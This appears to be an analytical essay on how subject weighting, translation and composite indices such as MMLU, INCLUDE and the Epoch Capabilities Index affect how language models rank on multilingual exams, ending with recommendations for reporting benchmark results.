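Two models can get the same overall score when one is good at mathematics and weak in local literature and the other is the reverse. How such models rank depends on the exam's mix of questions, which designers rarely choose with language models in mind.

### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

The Brazilian written exams provide an example. In the results from Santos and colleagues, Sabiá-4 scored 79.7 in mathematics and 89.8 in history, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.5 and 86.6. Suppose an exam contains only these two subjects, and mathematics makes up a share w of the total. The overall scores are then:

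- Sabiá-4: 89.8 − 10.1w
- Qwen3.5-27B: 86.6 − 1.1w

The scores are equal when 9.0w = 3.2, or w ≈ 0.36. Sabiá-4 leads if mathematics is less than about 36% of the exam, and Qwen3.5-27B leads if it is more. Over all nine subjects in the real exam, Qwen3.5-27B scored slightly higher, at 86.7 against 86.0. Chance may explain part of the difference between models this close, but the same arithmetic applies to models that are further apart.

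The next table applies these scores to the subject mixes of other benchmarks. It treats all science as mathematics and everything else as history, so it illustrates the effect of the mix but doesn't predict either model's score.

| Benchmark | Science and mathematics | Sabiá-4 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE, light version | 0% | 89.8 | 86.6 |
| INCLUDE, main version | 9% | 88.9 | 86.5 |
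| MMLU, all questions weighted equally | 22% | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| MMLU, all subjects weighted equally | 33% | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| MMLU-ProX | 44% | 85.4 | 86.1 |

Romanou and colleagues limited the main version of INCLUDE to 550 questions per language, with at most 50 in science and mathematics. A model that improved by 20 percentage points on those 50 questions would gain less than 2 points overall. The light version has up to 250 questions per language, all on region-specific subjects. These choices are reasonable for a test of regional knowledge, but they make the overall score a poor measure of general ability in Armenian or Greek, because it depends very little on calculation.

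The two MMLU rows use the same questions. Science and mathematics make up 19 of the 57 subjects but only 22% of the questions, because the other subjects have more questions on average. Averaging the subject scores therefore gives science and mathematics about 1.5 times the weight they get from averaging over all the questions. Publications don't always state which average they used.

### One ability or two in MMLU

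Since 77.6% of MMLU's questions are outside science and mathematics, its total could be a poor guide to how well a model calculates. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, checked this with the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 test questions. They estimated the difficulty of each question with a two-parameter item response formula, which is the one Brazil's exam board uses without its term for guessing:

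P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a sets how sharply a question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. The main analysis therefore does not account for blind guessing, which gives the right answer to an MMLU question a quarter of the time.

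They then fitted a second version that gives each model two abilities, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.965. It would have been 1 if MMLU measured only one ability, and the estimated probability that it was above 0.99 was essentially zero. The researchers also hid 5% of the answers before fitting, and the version with two abilities predicted the hidden answers better.

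The two abilities are therefore separable, but the practical difference is small for most models. The improvement in prediction was statistically clear because there were about 700,000 hidden answers, but it was small. On average, it raised the formula's probability for the model's actual answer by about 0.03%. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so they share about 93% of their variation. For 83.5% of the models, the two were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The exceptions included models trained for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose ability in science and mathematics was 0.88 standard deviations above its ability in other subjects.

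The choice of models probably raised the correlation. They range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and a very small model will do worse than a very large one in almost any subject. The two abilities could easily be less closely related among ten leading models of similar strength. Many of the models are also near-copies, with only 50 distinct combinations of family and size. None are closed, so they can't show whether the result holds for the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

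A buyer who chose the 50 models with the highest overall scores would have missed 11 of the top 50 in science and mathematics, or 22% (95% confidence interval 16% to 28%). For subjects outside science and mathematics, the buyer would have missed only 8%.

However, much of the 22% comes from using a smaller set of questions. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets of questions as large as the science and mathematics set, the total missed 14.4% of the top 50 on average. When they instead drew 19 whole subjects at random, it missed 22.4%. The total is therefore no worse a guide to science and mathematics than to a typical third of the subjects. A buyer who cares about a particular group of subjects should look at the scores for that group.

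### Whether MMLU mainly measures retrieval

Paquin and Jain go further and conclude that the MMLU total mainly measures how well a model retrieves facts. Their data don't really establish this, because they never sorted the questions by whether they need recall or reasoning. Instead, they grouped science and mathematics separately from other subjects, a division they admit is imperfect. For example, college biology is in the science group but requires plenty of recall, and formal logic is grouped with the other subjects although it requires chains of inference.

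Nine measures calculated from the text of each question were meant to capture the kind of thinking it requires. One estimates the longest chain of linked operations in the question, and another measures how much of the text consists of names. Together, the nine measures explained only 3.57% of the differences in difficulty, while the subject alone explained about 13.5%.

Chain length, the measure most relevant to the claim, supports it least. Longer chains were associated with harder questions almost as strongly in other subjects as in science and mathematics. If questions in other subjects only tested retrieval, this association should have been weaker there. Chain length may also be too crude a measure to detect reasoning. It was only weakly related to the number of calculation steps in a set of school word problems, and it did not track the difficulty of competition problems once the researchers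 allowed for the length of the problems.

Only one of the nine measures differed clearly between the two groups after the strictest statistical correction. Questions with more names were harder in science and mathematics but not in other subjects. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add conditions to a calculation but help a model recall a fact. This explanation is possible, but they didn't test it directly.

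The researchers also report that stronger models lose slightly more accuracy as chains get longer. If two models each had an 80% chance of knowing an answer, a chain one standard deviation longer would reduce that to about 75% for an average model and 73% for a model one unit stronger. These figures account for guessing. The researchers' first estimate did not, and it suggested a large effect, with a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and its sensitivity to chain length. Simulated models with no such effect produced a correlation of −0.90, because weak models can't fall much below the 25% they would get by guessing.

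The conclusion about retrieval may still be roughly right for other reasons. Sprague and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of written steps on MMLU came from questions involving an equals sign, which suggests that most other questions need little calculation. But such questions may test reading or judgement rather than memory.

### Translated scores and native rankings

In many languages, the overall score that developers publish comes from a translation of MMLU. Thellmann and colleagues made seven comparisons between translated MMLU and native tests. They found that scores on translated MMLU matched scores on the Swedish entrance exams much better than scores on factual questions about Sweden.

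They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models. With 29 models there are 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.89 means that about 22 pairs are in the opposite order on the two tests, and 0.51 means about 100 are.

High agreement may reflect only general model strength. The last column of the table therefore shows the additional variation between models, in percentage points, that the translated score explained after accounting for model size and reading ability in the language.

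| Native test | Agreement | Models shared by both top fives | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 | 12.8 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 | 2.4 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | 7.6 |
| Norwegian quiz | 0.85 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 3 | 0.9 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 | 3.5 |

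The increase held up under all the researchers' checks for the first four tests. For the Danish tests and the Estonian part of INCLUDE, it was significant with all 29 models included but sometimes lost significance when the researchers left out one model family. It was not significant for facts about Sweden (p = 0.242).

That last result isn't evidence that translated MMLU is useless for predicting performance on Swedish facts. The translated score explained more additional variation there than it did for the Estonian school exams. For the Estonian exams, model size and reading ability already explained 95% of the variation, so the researchers could detect a small improvement. For the Swedish facts, the p-value implies that about 60% of the variation remained unexplained even with the translated score, and 29 models are too few to detect a modest effect against that much noise. When the researchers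 also controlled for the models' English MMLU scores, only one of their two tests favoured a small positive effect.

The amount of local content doesn't fully explain the order of the table either. By the researchers' count, about 95% of the Danish citizenship questions are culturally sensitive, yet agreement there was 0.82. But the translated score added less than one point to the prediction, so most of that agreement probably came from general model strength. Translated MMLU is enough for someone who wants to know roughly how good a model is in Danish, but choosing between the five best models requires the Danish tests, because only three models appear in both top fives.

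### Rankings on culturally sensitive questions

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the MMLU questions their annotators had reviewed, then separately on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic ones. They report an average of 7.3 position changes per language on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the agnostic ones.

These figures are totals for all 14 models, so the average model moved by only about half a place on the sensitive questions and a quarter of a place on the agnostic ones. In the 16 languages with human translations (including the English original), no model moved more than three places. Thellmann and colleagues found similar stability in their five languages, where the rankings on sensitive and agnostic questions from translated MMLU agreed at 0.91 to 0.94.

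Small changes can still be systematic. On the sensitive questions, Qwen2.5-32B dropped in 13 of the 16 languages, while Llama-3.1-70B rose one place in 11. Qwen2.5-7B dropped three places in five languages. Random error is unlikely to move the same models in the same direction so often, although the languages aren't independent tests because they all share the same underlying questions.

The mix of subjects, rather than cultural content, may explain these changes. Science and mathematics make up 33.3% of the reviewed questions but only 2.9% of the sensitive ones. A model that is relatively strong in mathematics will therefore compare less well with other models on the sensitive questions than on all the reviewed questions, even if its cultural knowledge equals theirs.

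The mix of questions also affects whether culturally sensitive questions look easier or harder than culturally agnostic ones. On the full set of reviewed questions, models scored higher on the sensitive ones, which Singh and colleagues attribute to their larger share of humanities and social science questions. On a smaller version with 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions per language, the models scored higher on the agnostic ones.

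### The case for a single scale

Composite scores make models comparable even though few are tested on the same benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average would favour models tested on easy benchmarks. It would also mix old benchmarks, on which every recent model scores close to 100%, with new ones that older models can't do at all.

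Their method is similar to the MMLU audit's, but it treats each benchmark as if it were one question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The fitting procedure estimates all three from the scores, so nobody has to set the difficulties by hand. The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

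Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same ten-point gain on the index therefore raises the WeirdML score by 20 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 47.

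A single overall score predicts results on separate benchmarks fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. The overall score also doesn't seem to depend heavily on which benchmarks are chosen. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and another index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions.

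Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. They chose it for simplicity and wanted to see how well it worked and where it failed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images.

### What a single scale leaves out

A composite score reflects only the benchmarks in it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch index draws on coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps), knowledge and writing. It has no category for non-English exams. The October version of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category. None of its nine components is a multilingual exam. The company does run the smaller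 version of Global MMLU, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists that test among additional evaluations outside the index. A model could therefore get much better or much worse at Urdu literature without any change in its Intelligence Index score.

Adding that test to the index wouldn't help much, because the three best models score 93.2%, 92.7% and 92.2% in Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, too close to separate reliably.

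Whether the omission matters depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI warns that some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any benchmark.

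Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so a higher index would usually mean better answers about Pakistani poetry too. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately but work on many at once. A subject that few customers ask for could then fall far behind.

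The same article finds some evidence for the contingent view. One general component accounts for about half the variation in the scores. A second, much smaller component separates models good at agentic tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics, with Claude models at the agentic end. The second component is only borderline significant. Other analyses differ on how many abilities there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found a single general factor.

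The article suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the results follow the general component. Urdu literature is a reasonable candidate. Among the six models in the Urdu table, the rank correlation between mathematics and literature is 0.77, close to Epoch's median for pairs of benchmarks. Six models are far too few for a firm estimate, but their ranking in literature roughly matches their general strength.

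A general index may correctly predict which of two models will do better in literature, even if neither does well enough for a teacher to rely on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got nearly every mathematics question right but only about 60% of the literature questions. Krakauer (2026) similarly notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general" intelligence in psychology describes how closely abilities are correlated, not how many abilities someone has.

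A composite score is also hard to translate into anything concrete, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out. A school in Lahore can't work out from an index of 155 how many mistakes to expect in a history lesson, and needs the history score for that.

Subject scores can use the same scale as an overall score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the group's estimates of benchmark difficulty and recalculates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in mathematics or software engineering. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity, which the general index barely covered. An index of local knowledge could be built from native exams in the same way, if enough models were tested on them.

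Profiles have a drawback too, because each score is based on fewer questions. A 900-question exam split across nine subjects and two kinds of content has an average of 50 questions per score, so some of the differences in the profile will be due to chance. The sensible compromise is to shortlist models by total score and choose among them by subject score, with enough questions in the subjects that matter for the decision.

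### How to report the results

Most of the information that readers need already exists when researchers finish a test, so reporting it would cost little.

Researchers should report separate scores for each subject, and for local and shared questions within it, and state how many questions each score is based on. Singh and colleagues recommend separate scores for culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions, but that split alone mostly compares humanities with science. Splitting history into national and world history avoids this problem by comparing questions within the same subject. Labeling questions by whether they need recall or several dependent steps would also help. Researchers who also publish a total should state the weights and show whether the ranking changes under another plausible mix, such as equal weight for every subject.

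The most useful human baseline is the percentage of candidates who correctly answered each question the model was given, rather than a scaled mark like ENEM's. It lets readers check whether a model scored low in mathematics because the questions were hard.

**Reasoning setting.** Alongside a score, researchers should report the exact model version, the thinking setting, the token limit and whether the model had room to write out its steps. They should also report the average number of tokens the model produced, since some models reason even when the prompt asks for a single letter. They should count unreadable and unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. Where the budget allows, running the same questions with thinking on and off shows how much of the gap between subjects depends on the setting.

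**Error bars.** *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and lists failure to separate signal from noise as a recurring problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends using statistical methods to compare models and analyzing their errors. If a model scores around 80% in two subjects, it takes about 490 questions per subject to distinguish a 5-point gap from zero. With 500 questions on regional subjects and 50 in science, as in the main version of INCLUDE, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points either way.

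Asking the same questions in English shows how much the language lowers the score. The comparison is also more precise because both versions contain the same easy and hard questions. On the Iranian doctoral exams, GPT-5 got 34 of the 433 questions right only in English and 28 right only in Persian, a difference of 1.4 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 points if the two versions were treated as separate exams, but matching the answers question by question reduces it to about 1.8. Matching requires the result for every question, so researchers should publish those results along with the averages.

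Someone who knows both languages needs to check the translation before anyone interprets the difference. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues examined samples from Icelandic benchmarks and judged less than 10% of the machine-translated MMLU questions valid (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, 2026). They looked at only 28 of those questions and didn't agree closely on the labels, so the true share is uncertain. But they found no severely flawed questions among 109 from another benchmark that people had translated and adapted to Iceland. In one question from a reading test that was supposed to be free of machine translation, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version gave the word for the bird.
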